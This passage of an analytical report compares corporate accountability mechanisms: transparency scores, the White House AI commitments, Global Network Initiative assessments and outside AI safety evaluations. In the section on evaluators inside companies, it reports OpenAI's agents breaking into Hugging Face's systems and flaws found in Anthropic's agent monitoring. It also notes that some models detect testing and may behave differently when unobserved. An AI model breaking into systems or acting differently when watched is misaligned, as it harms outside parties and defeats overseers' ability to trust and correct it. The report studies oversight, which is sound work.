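Parsons nevertheless judged the reports "somewhat effective" because they had changed how companies behaved and drawn the interest of outsiders, but he found them largely ineffective at making governments more accountable. This is a mixed result, since holding governments to account was a large part of the reports' original purpose, but it is better than critics usually suggest when they dismiss transparency reports as only public relations.

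When a company publishes a report that critics find inadequate, it may change its practice, or at least its next report. Ballard and Parsons describe TekSavvy, a small Canadian internet provider, changing its policies in response to critics' questions. After sharp criticism, Verizon began promising to notify users when someone demanded their data, unless the law forbade it. This promise helps users if Verizon keeps it, because a user who receives a notice can hire a lawyer.

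Old disclosures also make it possible to see when a company starts disclosing less. MTN had once published its Iranian figures, so Ndiwalana could point out that it had dropped them. A company that never discloses anything avoids this kind of criticism, but a scoring system that gives zero points for silence at least penalizes it.

### The 2023 White House commitments, scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to do for AI what RDR does for digital rights. It scores all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments: seven in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024.

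The text contains eight commitments but doesn't specify what a company must do to satisfy any of them. Wang and colleagues split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to an excerpt from the text. A company got a point only if the researchers found evidence in its own public documents, up to December 31, 2024, that it had done what the excerpt described. They ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

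Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The two agreed 76% of the time, which Wang and colleagues call substantial. But companies earned about half the points, and two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time, so 76% is less impressive than it sounds. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments, which is plausible, since it is hard to say what would count as "protecting children", for instance.

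The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Amazon and Meta both scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Try to provoke dangerous behaviour before release (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% |
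| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and safety | 7 | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting them. (The paper also gives an average of 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which appears with 0% in one place and 100% in another. Counting it as zero gives 17% and eleven companies at zero; counting it as 100% gives 23% and ten.)

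The low score is good evidence that the public can't tell how well companies protect their weights. But it is weak evidence that eleven companies left their weights unprotected, because some signatories mostly don't develop models, and those that do have good reason not to tell thieves how their defences work. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that each of the three indicators was satisfied by at least one company, so some disclosure must be possible. Anthropic, for example, said that it has a programme to detect disloyal employees, which gives a thief little help.

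The highest average, by contrast, is inflated. Half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images, so they had nothing to mark, but the researchers still gave them the full four points out of 30, as many as Apple earned in total. RDR would have dropped the questions as not applicable. If Wang and colleagues had done the same, the overall average would have been about four percentage points lower. Among the eight companies that did make such models, the average for marking was still 84%, the best result for any commitment.

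Some of the other points were also easy to earn. All 16 companies got one for belonging to an information-sharing forum, because they had all joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse, according to the paper. The researchers credited any constructive step, even where the company's other behaviour contradicted it.

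Red-teaming received less credit. Only OpenAI and Anthropic published evidence of testing for all the kinds of risk the commitment names, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and models copying themselves. They were also the only companies with evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the rest. Membership usually earned a point for sharing information about risks, but one point in 30 accounts for only about 3 of the 33 percentage points between the two groups. The members may be more conscientious, but they are also mostly large companies at the frontier, with the staff to write long reports and the kind of models the commitments were written for.

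### How a disclosure score can rank companies wrongly

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, show how disclosure can differ from practice. Alder does 24 of the 30 things on the list but publishes evidence of only 12, because its security team dislikes publicity and its lawyers dislike making statements that could be quoted in court. Birch does 15 and publishes evidence of all of them, but it also publishes six policies that its staff don't follow. One of these policies limits access to model weights to a few named employees, although half the engineers have the password.

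| | Things it does | True score | Points from published evidence | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 24 of 30 | 80% | 12 | 40% |
| Birch | 15 of 30 | 50% | 15 + 6 = 21 | 70% |

Alder is 30 percentage points better than Birch but scores 30 points lower on the rubric. A newspaper report exposing Birch's password problem would not change the result, because the method excludes journalism.

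Changes in scores over time can mislead in the same way. If Alder publishes everything it already does, its score doubles to 80% without any change in conduct. Birch's score stays at 70% even if it drops five of its real practices, as long as it leaves the web pages up. So the improvement RDR found at Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent is hard to interpret.

The rubric would rank Alder and Birch correctly if both published evidence of about the same share of what they did and neither made false claims. Real companies may be closer to that than these two are. Wang and colleagues also refused some points to companies that claimed too much. Salesforce, for example, counted its rewards for reporting software flaws towards its commitment, but the researchers gave no credit because it hadn't said the scheme covered its AI systems. A careful reader can notice when a claim doesn't match the promise but can't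 detect a false claim that does match it.

### Whether the companies had promised to disclose

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, promised disclosure. A company with a low score could therefore object that it never promised to show that it had kept the others. They reply that the companies made their promises publicly and had spoken in favour of transparency, and that one stated aim of the commitments was to earn the public's trust. They also argue that scoring only what companies publish is fair in one respect, because each company controls its own score.

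The reply holds completely for the sixth commitment. Its seven indicators concern publication, so a company that published nothing about them did not do what it had promised. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) received the point for reporting safety evaluations. This is fairly direct evidence that several companies fell short of a promise. It is not conclusive for every company, because the commitments covered only models above a certain level of capability, and some flagship models may have fallen below it.

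For the other 23 indicators, the reply supports a weaker conclusion. It is fair to criticise a company that asks for trust and offers no evidence, but missing evidence does not prove that the company broke a promise. The 52% average combines both kinds of indicator, so it would be wrong to report it as "AI companies kept about half of their promises".

Wang and colleagues propose making disclosure part of every commitment, for example by having each company report after six months on what it did to meet each one. Anthropic already had a web page that listed its promises alongside its actions. Required reporting would have helped with Alder, which could no longer have treated silence as the safe choice. It would not have stopped Birch, which is willing to publish, so someone from outside the company would need to try the password.

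### Whether disclosure scores predict conduct

Alder and Birch show that a disclosure score can be badly wrong, but not how often. To find that out, researchers would have to measure companies' conduct separately and compare it with the scores. No published study appears to have done this for RDR's index or for the White House commitments.

Some studies come close to testing whether the companies with the best reports behave best. Parsons found that publishing reports had changed companies' behaviour, which is a different question. Ballard and Parsons say they did not test whether good reports lead to accountability, and call this perhaps the most significant gap in their study. Wang and colleagues cite a study of RDR's 2018 index. The study, based on internal documents and interviews with 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, found that the index gave campaigners information they could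 use, though campaigners can use a score even if it predicts conduct poorly.

In benchmarks of workers' rights outside the technology industry, US companies on average lead on commitments and governance but fall behind on practical matters such as recruitment, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. If technology companies are similar, a high governance score should give users very little reassurance.

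It would be difficult to test properly whether disclosure is related to conduct. RDR's platform index has only 14 companies, so the rank correlation between the two would have to be above about 0.54 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A test would probably miss a moderate relationship. The larger problem is getting data on conduct. The companies hold most of it, and the scores exist because outsiders can't see it.

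Until someone runs such a test, it is reasonable to treat a high score as slight evidence of good conduct and a low score as a reason to ask questions. A detailed policy takes some effort to write, so a company that writes one is probably somewhat more likely to care about the subject. That is a guess, and the cases of MTN and Telenor suggest not relying on it much.

### What outsiders can check for themselves

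The AI comparison is more hopeful here, because outsiders can check a good deal of the conduct that matters by testing the product, without the developer's cooperation. A researcher could test whether the companies that published good evidence of red-teaming released models that are harder to misuse. Anyone with an account can check whether a generated image carries the promised mark. Outsiders can't check the security of model weights this way, or how a company handles a model that it uses only internally.

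Some of what companies do in digital rights is also visible. When an operator blocks a website or shuts down a network, outsiders can detect it, and the rights group Access Now and its partners counted 313 shutdowns in 2025. But outsiders usually can't see who gave the order or whether the company resisted. Secret demands for data are even harder to detect, because the service keeps working normally for the person whose messages the company has handed over. Researchers can test a released AI model by asking it for help with a nerve agent, but they have no similar way to test how a platform responds to a demand from a secret police force.

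## Confidential assessments in the Global Network Initiative

Finding out how a platform handles secret demands requires inside access, which the Global Network Initiative (GNI) arranges for assessors of its member companies. The assessors read internal documents and interview staff, so they learn much more than they could from a transparency report. But the public has to rely on a summary and on the GNI board's statement that the company is making a good-faith effort.

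### How an assessment works

After a year of membership in the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a company assesses itself and discusses its answers with GNI's board. An outside assessor then reviews the company every two or three years, using a procedure GNI revised in May 2024.

The company picks the assessor from a list of accredited firms, negotiates the fee and pays it. Financial audits work in much the same way, and in both cases a firm hoping for more work has a reason to go easy on its client. The Global Network Initiative's *Assessment FAQ* rules out the most obvious conflicts by barring the people who carry out an assessment from taking a job with the company, or doing other GNI-related work for it, for 12 months afterwards. But assessments come at least two years apart, so the ban will normally have expired by the time the company hires someone for the next one.

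The assessor starts with a questionnaire about the company's procedures. It covers, for example, whether the board receives reports on human rights and what staff do when a government doesn't put a demand in writing. The company may draft most of the answers, which the assessor then checks, but only the assessor may write the part on strengths, concerns and recommendations. GNI strongly recommends no more than 50 words on how the board oversees the company's GNI commitments, and no more than 500 on the entire procedure for handling government demands.

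The assessor also examines particular cases, typically eight, to see how the procedures worked in practice. GNI suggests that four should concern specific government demands and at least two due diligence. Members from outside the industry can nominate cases, but the company and the assessor settle the final list. If they leave out a nominated case, the assessor must explain why in the report.

A company may withhold information from its assessor because a law forbids disclosure, or to protect legal advice, users' privacy, contracts or its competitive position. It must tell the assessor what it is withholding as specifically as practicable, and the assessor must state whether the remaining access was sufficient. The assessor can include non-public information in the report only with the company's express permission. The company gets two chances to correct drafts and remove confidential material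 before GNI's reviewers see the report.

The reviewers come from GNI's accountability committee. They can read the report online for three weeks before they meet, but they can't download or print it. At the meeting they spend at least an hour questioning the assessor and the company. The assessor may know things that would answer the reviewers' questions but can't reveal anything that the company kept out of the report.

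The reviewers then vote, excluding the company under review. GNI's voting template has six company representatives, three from rights groups, two academics and one investor. A favourable finding needs eight of the twelve votes and at least half of each group. The companies therefore can't clear a fellow company on their own, and two of the three rights groups, or the investor alone, could block a favourable finding. But if an unfavourable finding needs the same majority, as the template implies, at least three of the six company representatives would have to vote against a fellow company, and their own companies may face a similar panel a year later.

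GNI's board makes the final decision. If an assessment uncovers problems, the company has to produce a plan to correct them. The board can also place the company under special review for 120 days and, if that fails, end its membership.

The public learns the board's decision on each company, along with a summary of progress and some general lessons. GNI needs a company's permission to publish any non-public information about it. Each company must also publish its own account of the outcome, in whatever form it likes. GNI asks companies to avoid words such as "compliance" and "pass" in these accounts, which makes it harder for readers to mistake a finding of good faith for a finding that the company has no problems.

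### The results so far

The most detailed public account of an assessment cycle is the Global Network Initiative's *The GNI Principles at Work* (2023), which covers the assessments of 2021 and 2022. Six firms, including Deloitte and the law firm Foley Hoag, assessed 11 companies. They conducted 114 interviews, about ten per company, and examined 88 cases. They also reviewed thousands of pages of documents, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023). All the assessors reported having enough access. When they couldn't get a copy of a document, they interviewed managers, asked for written answers or read the document on an employee's screen.

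The board found that all 11 companies were making good-faith efforts. In the first cycle, GNI had found all three of its founding companies in compliance, according to Access Now's *Access welcomes the first round of GNI assessments*. All 14 findings in those two cycles were favourable. There is no sign that GNI found against any company in the two cycles in between, and the three founders were assessed in both and remained members.

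A perfect record could mean that the members behave well or that the assessment is easy to pass. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 70% chance that a given member handles government demands conscientiously. If conscientious companies pass 99% of the time and careless ones 95%, a pass raises the observer's estimate only to 71%. If careless companies pass half the time, a pass raises it to 82%.

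The record gives some idea of which test is closer to GNI's. If 30% of members were careless, all 14 findings would be passes about 73% of the time under the lenient test and about 9% of the time under the strict one. (This treats the findings as independent, although the three founders account for six of them.) So either GNI's test is fairly lenient or GNI has few careless members. The second explanation is plausible, because a company that planned to ignore its users' rights would have little reason to join and pay for assessments. The evidence that would settle the question is in the confidential reports.

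Telenor's case shows how little an outsider can infer from a favourable finding. The 2021/2022 cycle covered conduct from October 2019 to October 2021, which includes the first eight months after the coup in Myanmar. The assessor examined seven Telenor cases, and the board found good faith. Telenor did not admit until 2026 that it had given the junta data on suspected opponents. The assessor may have studied the junta's demands for that data and the board concluded that Telenor had done what it could, or the assessor may never have heard of them. The public finding could have been the same either way, particularly since GNI's assessments don't judge how a company handled any individual case.

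### The current cycle

Six companies completed assessments in 2025: Google, Meta, MTN, Verizon, the Wikimedia Foundation and Zoom. *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026) describes the assessors' praise and recommendations. Much of the praise is for structures, such as Verizon's team of human rights attorneys and the process through which Meta's staff can raise a problem with the chief executive. Several companies also used their assessments to explain how they comply with European regulation. Google, for instance, added the requirements of the EU's Digital Services Act to risk procedures that GNI's principles had already influenced.

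The recommendations are more informative than the praise. One is that Zoom create a dedicated human rights function under a senior manager. Another is that the Wikimedia Foundation write standard protocols for answering governments, so that its responses are consistent across countries. A third is that MTN simplify its human rights playbook and adapt it for regional staff who aren't experts, which suggests that the people most likely to receive a government demand might struggle to use the instructions for handling it. Critics can ask next year whether MTN has rewritten the playbook.

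After the first assessment cycle, Access Now complained that GNI had not broken its detailed recommendations down by company, so groups outside GNI couldn't hold any particular company to them. GNI has since improved its reporting and now identifies at least some of the recommendations each company received.

The information arrives late, though. GNI published its report on the 2025 assessments in November 2026, and Anjum (2026) writes in *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* that information about the 2026 assessments will follow in 2027. Under GNI's schedule, the review period for established members assessed in the first half of 2025 began in April 2022, so some of the conduct was more than four years old before the public could read about it. That delay may be tolerable for a telecom company whose procedures change slowly, but a report on AI models that took as long would mostly describe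 models that developers had already replaced.

### What eight cases can reveal

The 88 cases in the 2021/2022 cycle average eight per company. GNI acknowledges that a company may receive thousands of demands in the same period, and warns readers not to infer from the cases how the company handled the rest.

The arithmetic supports the warning. Suppose a company makes a serious mistake in 1% of its decisions about government demands, and an assessor examines eight decisions at random. The chance that all eight are sound is 0.99 to the power of 8, or about 92%, so the assessor would usually find nothing wrong. Yet if the company had received 10,000 demands, it would have made 100 serious mistakes, each of which might have put somebody in prison.

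Even this is a little generous, because only 39 of the 88 cases concerned a particular demand, or between three and four per company. An assessor who reviewed four randomly chosen decisions would miss the fault 96% of the time, and would need to review about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

A small sample is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If a company mishandled a quarter of its demands, a random sample of eight cases would include none of the mishandled ones only 10% of the time. Even if GNI chose its cases at random, it would learn very little about rare mistakes, though it would have a good chance of catching a company whose procedures had broken down.

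GNI doesn't choose cases at random, and it shouldn't, because serious mistakes are probably concentrated in places where courts are weak and officials threaten local staff. Suppose the company mishandles 30% of demands in one such country. If four of the eight cases are drawn at random from that country, the assessor has only a 24% chance of missing the problem. A rights group that has heard about a suspicious arrest can improve the odds further by nominating that case.

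But a company that picks the cases can avoid all its mistakes, because it knows far more than anyone else about where they are. Access Now raised this worry about the first cycle, in which the companies proposed the cases from a set that only they knew. GNI has since improved a good deal. In 2021/2022, 68 of the 88 cases were chosen in response to suggestions from members outside the industry. The company still has to agree to the list, but it can't quietly drop an awkward nomination, because the reviewers will read the assessor's explanation.

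But the outsiders can only nominate cases they have heard of. If a company secretly gave the police a dissident's location, and the police never mentioned it in court, nobody outside would know to ask about it.

Because the cases are chosen deliberately, they also can't be used to estimate the company's overall error rate. It is encouraging if the assessor finds no mistakes where they are most likely. But if the assessor does find one, eight hand-picked cases aren't enough to determine whether the company made three such mistakes or three hundred. The cases are therefore more useful to the company, which can learn how its procedures fail, than to members of the public who want to know how often that happens.

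In the current cycle GNI has moved further in this direction by letting a company present a live case to the accountability committee for advice before its assessment. This may help the company's users while the outcome is still open, whereas a report two years later comes too late to help them. Some of the people who later judge the company may therefore have advised it on one of the eight cases.

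### Two resignations

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a founding member that had spent two years helping to negotiate GNI's principles, resigned in 2013 after the Snowden leaks on US surveillance. EFF accepted that many people in the companies disliked the surveillance and that GNI's members wanted permission to say more. But the law prevented the companies from telling even their GNI partners what the government had made them do. EFF concluded that no audit, "no matter how independent", would uncover the resulting security weaknesses.

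An assessor can't report what the company is not allowed to reveal, so more cases, a tougher assessor or publication of the full reports would not have answered this objection. The assessor's statement about access doesn't help much either, because someone who doesn't know that an order exists can't easily judge whether its omission matters.

EFF's argument applies only to secret orders. An assessor can still examine how Google answered an ordinary court order from Brazil. But the board reaches a single finding on each company, so the finding also covers the company's handling of secret orders, which the assessor may have had no legal way to examine. EFF said it could not take part until the United States had seriously reformed its surveillance programmes. Congress passed some reforms in 2015, but GNI's 2023 report still listed national security letters and foreign intelligence orders among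 the things American companies may be unable to disclose to an assessor.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights left GNI in February 2016, when seven telecom companies joined as observers. In *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (2016), the center objected that GNI had set the terms for admitting the telecom companies before its members agreed on what they could reasonably expect of companies. The center also thought GNI's annual budget of well under $1 million was far too small for an organisation meant to hold the world's largest technology companies to account.

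The center's founders had taken part in the negotiations that created GNI, and they understood that GNI would set common standards and examine whether companies complied with them. The center's most damaging charge was that the board had "retreated from this fundamental commitment" over the previous year. It didn't describe the decisions it had in mind, so outsiders can't easily judge whether it was right. GNI's later wording fits the complaint, since GNI called its founding companies compliant in the first cycle but now asks members not to use the term. But GNI can still order corrective action or expel a member, and its own rules still refer to compliance, so it may have become more careful about what it claims without becoming more lenient with companies.

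Changes in American law would have met much of EFF's objection, even if GNI's board had stayed the same. GNI could have resolved the NYU center's complaint itself by judging companies more strictly on the evidence it had. Both groups were inside GNI when they lost confidence in it, so their resignations are better evidence than criticism from a group that never joined. But many other rights groups with the same access stayed, and EFF said it supported them.

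### The argument for confidentiality

GNI's main reply to its critics is that confidentiality makes companies candid. A manager who expects a mistake to become public will hide it or call a lawyer. If the manager trusts everyone in the room to keep it confidential, the company can admit the mistake and ask for advice, and the rights groups can learn how it really makes decisions. They would learn less from a public hearing, where the company's press office would have vetted every answer.

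GNI also withholds details to protect companies' ability to resist excessive government demands. Its *Assessment Reports* page explains that public reports combine cases and leave out some names for this reason. For example, if GNI revealed that an operator delays shutdown orders by sending them to its head office for review, the government could forbid the operator from doing so again.

Both arguments are plausible, and the need to protect tactics is hard to dispute where local staff are at risk. Nobody has tested the claim about candour by comparing open assessments with closed ones, but companies have changed their practices after confidential assessments, which is some indirect evidence for it. Google responded to earlier recommendations by training its content and government-affairs teams on human rights and holding an internal symposium on the subject. Vodafone expanded its training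 and added checks on whether its national subsidiaries follow the group's policy on helping the police. Yahoo arranged for the teams that handle police requests to share what they know.

These are real changes, and a company that cared only about publicity would have had little reason to make some of them, such as the new check on Vodafone's subsidiaries, which would impress few customers. But the evidence comes from GNI, and most of it concerns training, staffing and procedures, which don't show that companies refused more improper demands. Some of the changes might also have happened anyway, since the European Union was preparing its new rules for platforms in the same years.

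Even if the argument about candour is right, candour mainly benefits the people who take part in the review. A rights group that has read the report and questioned the assessor has good evidence about the company. Everyone else has only the board's finding, which is as reliable as the people who voted for it, and GNI keeps the votes confidential. Likewise, any secret evaluation, including the US government's unpublished review of AI models, may make the product safer but gives the public almost no way to tell.

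Confidentiality also weakens the assessment itself. Because GNI's reviewers include the company's competitors, the company has a legitimate reason to withhold trade secrets, and a law firm has to check every report for antitrust problems before the reviewers see it. An assessor who reported to a regulator, or to a panel with no companies on it, could put more in the report, but GNI would then lose some of the shared learning that attracts companies.

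GNI could publish more without giving up much candour. It already discloses how many cases were included in response to outside suggestions, and it could add how many suggestions each company turned down and why. It could also separate the times a law forced a company to withhold information from the times the company chose to. A ministry couldn't use either disclosure to work out how to get round a company's lawyers. Vote totals would be useful too, but if a panel has only one investor, a breakdown by group would reveal how that investor voted.

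## Outside testing of AI models and what follows from it

A GNI assessor sees a lot of a company but can tell the public very little about it. Outsiders who test AI models see less of the developer, but they often publish their findings and name the model, which avoids the worst weakness of GNI's reviews. The developer still decides who gets access and how much, just as a GNI member chooses its assessor. GNI is stronger on follow-up, because a member must produce a plan to correct any problems its assessment uncovers, whereas a developer can usually ignore an evaluator's report.

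### How evaluators get access

In a third-party evaluation, an organization other than the developer tests an AI model, usually shortly before its release. The developer chooses the evaluator and gives it remote access to a nearly finished version. The evaluator gives the model tasks, such as attacking a simulated computer network, and writes up the results, which the developer normally reviews before publication. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists at least nine groups, including American and British government institutes, that tested a single developer's models.

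In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information about it and not much time. A reassuring result is weaker evidence of safety under those conditions, because a tester with more time might have found a problem.

The companies have made only qualified promises to use outside testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes three safety frameworks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they will use outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI says it will do so "when available and feasible". A developer in a hurry could skip the outside tests for one release and say, perhaps truthfully, that there wasn't enough time for them to be feasible. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't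 solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test models before deployment. For now, each developer makes its own arrangements.

Some AI models can tell when someone is testing them, so evaluators also have to work out how the same model would behave when it thinks nobody is watching. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, describes this difficulty in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). GNI assessors don't face this problem because they read cases that are already over, so a company can't behave better in them once it knows an assessor is coming.

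Tests of the release version also miss how the company uses the model internally. In Gioino (2026), *'We can't trust them completely'*, Chan says that developers have run models internally without the usual safeguards, and that the evaluations they publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model. To learn about that use, an evaluator needs access inside the company.

### Evaluators inside the company

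In March 2026 an employee of METR, a safety research group, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. Charnock, Williams and colleagues call this kind of testing an embedded assessment. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

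Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, and in September Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access". OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors in November, on narrower terms. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. One of the four, Apollo Research, works with a list of pre-approved employees. If anyone else at OpenAI contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, which would make it hard for an employee to report a problem discreetly.

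OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. The assessors will also see some internal models and training processes, which is much more than a customer sees. But employees don't normally need approval to talk to each other, so the programme falls short of what Altman promised. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI had recently fired Korbak, and he may hold a grudge, but the published terms support his criticism.

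GNI's assessors may even have had better access to people. They routinely interview company staff, while two of OpenAI's four assessors may not get to interview anyone.

### Who pays

GNI's members pay their own assessors, and some AI developers pay the firms that test their models. Leonard Tang, chief executive of the testing firm Haize Labs, told Sherwood News that OpenAI had paid his firm to test GPT-4o. Tang also said that the field needed a tester "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest", a standard that a firm paid by the developer would struggle to meet.

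METR does better on this point. It is funded mainly by donations, accepts no funding from AI companies, and turns down gifts from employees of frontier developers. However, the companies do give it a significant amount of free access to their models, which it would otherwise have to pay for.

But an evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the developer. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced 12 in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download. So whenever METR reported on a closed American model, the developer had cooperated, and a developer that disliked the result could invite another evaluator next time.

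This gives METR a reason to be gentle, but it doesn't seem to have kept METR quiet. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to NPR, the assessment alarmed people in the field and led some to call for new regulation.

### What evaluators may publish

The terms of publication matter more to the public than who pays. Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe four possibilities: the evaluator publishes nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. GNI publishes only a summary. AI evaluators often publish their own detailed reports, usually after the developer has had a chance to object.

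OpenAI supports outside assessors in publishing their work after it reviews the text for confidentiality and accuracy. It also summarises some outside tests in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. In September 2026 it added a principle that assessors should give it time to fix what they find before publishing, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

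A company can reasonably ask for time to fix a flaw before an evaluator publishes it. If the evaluator has found a reliable way to get nerve agent instructions out of a chatbot, for example, the company needs to block it before the method becomes public. But the delay should have an end date. Otherwise the company can release the model and take as long as it likes to fix the flaw, while its customers don't know about it.

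Redaction is harder to police because readers can't judge a passage they can't see. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest that the developer have a narrow right to remove sensitive information, and that the evaluator keep control of the rest and state whether the removed material affects the conclusions.

Evaluators can protect real secrets and still publish their results. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. METR still publishes evaluations of such models, so protecting a company's secrets conflicts less with informing the public than GNI's arrangement suggests.

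### Whether companies act on the findings

Publishing an evaluation does little for safety if the developer changes nothing. In a November 2026 Belfer Center paper, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and three co-authors tried to measure how often developers respond. They reviewed 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

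Many findings in such reports are neutral or reassuring. The researchers classified 211 as adverse, meaning they rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. This standard is fair because a company can't easily dismiss a danger covered by the industry's own policies.

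The researchers then looked for company responses to the 179 findings that met their preset criteria for significant risk. To count, a response had to be a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the measure publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding.

For 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response of this kind. Governments did little better. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

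Companies do sometimes respond in public. In October 2026, after the period the study covered, METR publicly reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI then extended the monitoring.

### Fixes that nobody announced

The main limitation of the Belfer study is that it counts an undocumented fix as no response. If a developer read a report and fixed the flaw without telling anyone, the finding would be among the 154. It would also be among them if the developer announced the fix without mentioning the evaluator.

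The effect could be large. Only 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%, had a qualifying response. If companies documented every fix, they fixed 14% of the problems. If they documented half, they fixed 28%, and if they documented a quarter, they fixed 56%. They could have fixed most of the problems only if they left nearly three in four fixes undocumented.

It is quite possible that companies fixed flaws without saying so. Developers often deal with a flaw by training the next model differently, along with hundreds of other changes, and nobody may record which report prompted which change. A company's lawyers may not want it to admit that a product was dangerous, and a detailed account of a new safeguard can help people get around it. But every finding in the study was already public, so a company that had fixed one had less to hide and some credit to gain. The silence is therefore slight evidence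 that companies did nothing, but it would be wrong to report the 86% as the share of warnings they ignored.

The study could also understate or overstate how well companies responded. A company had little time to respond to a finding from August 2026, and it may have withdrawn some of the older models. But a measure counts as a response even if nobody checked that it worked, so some of the 25 may have achieved nothing. Casper also co-wrote the paper recommending embedded assessments, and the Belfer study ends by calling for formal procedures for access, response and follow-up. The researchers probably expected to find voluntary responses inadequate, which is a reason to look closely at how they classified the findings.

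The researchers' own conclusion is more modest than the headline figure. They say there is limited public evidence that developers respond consistently in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. Silent fixes don't weaken this conclusion, because outsiders can't verify them. If people can't tell whether a developer repaired a dangerous flaw or did nothing, the developer gets no credit for a repair and no blame for inaction, so concern for its reputation gives it little reason to act on the next report.

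### The US government's secret review framework

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary system under which national security agencies could examine the most capable models before release. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was ready. It did not disclose the document or the testing metrics, Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The next day OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to the framework.

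*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the terms, based partly on people familiar with the discussions. A developer may give the government a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but officials have not clearly defined either condition. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using benchmarks that may be classified.

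Under one reported provision, the model would stay in a high-security environment during the review, with detailed logs of access and limits on how the company's employees could use it. This would improve on ordinary outside testing because most outside evaluators can't see how developers use unreleased models internally.

The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download, including the Chinese models that most worry US officials. Some smaller American developers fear this exclusion will hurt them, because customers may prefer a closed model that looks government-approved.

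The administration chose not to publish the text. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for its release. Protect Democracy filed a records request and sued. According to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the government responded with 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. As of Marcus's writing on September 15, the framework was still secret, no change to its terms had been reported, and Protect Democracy was continuing its lawsuit.

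### The dispute over secrecy

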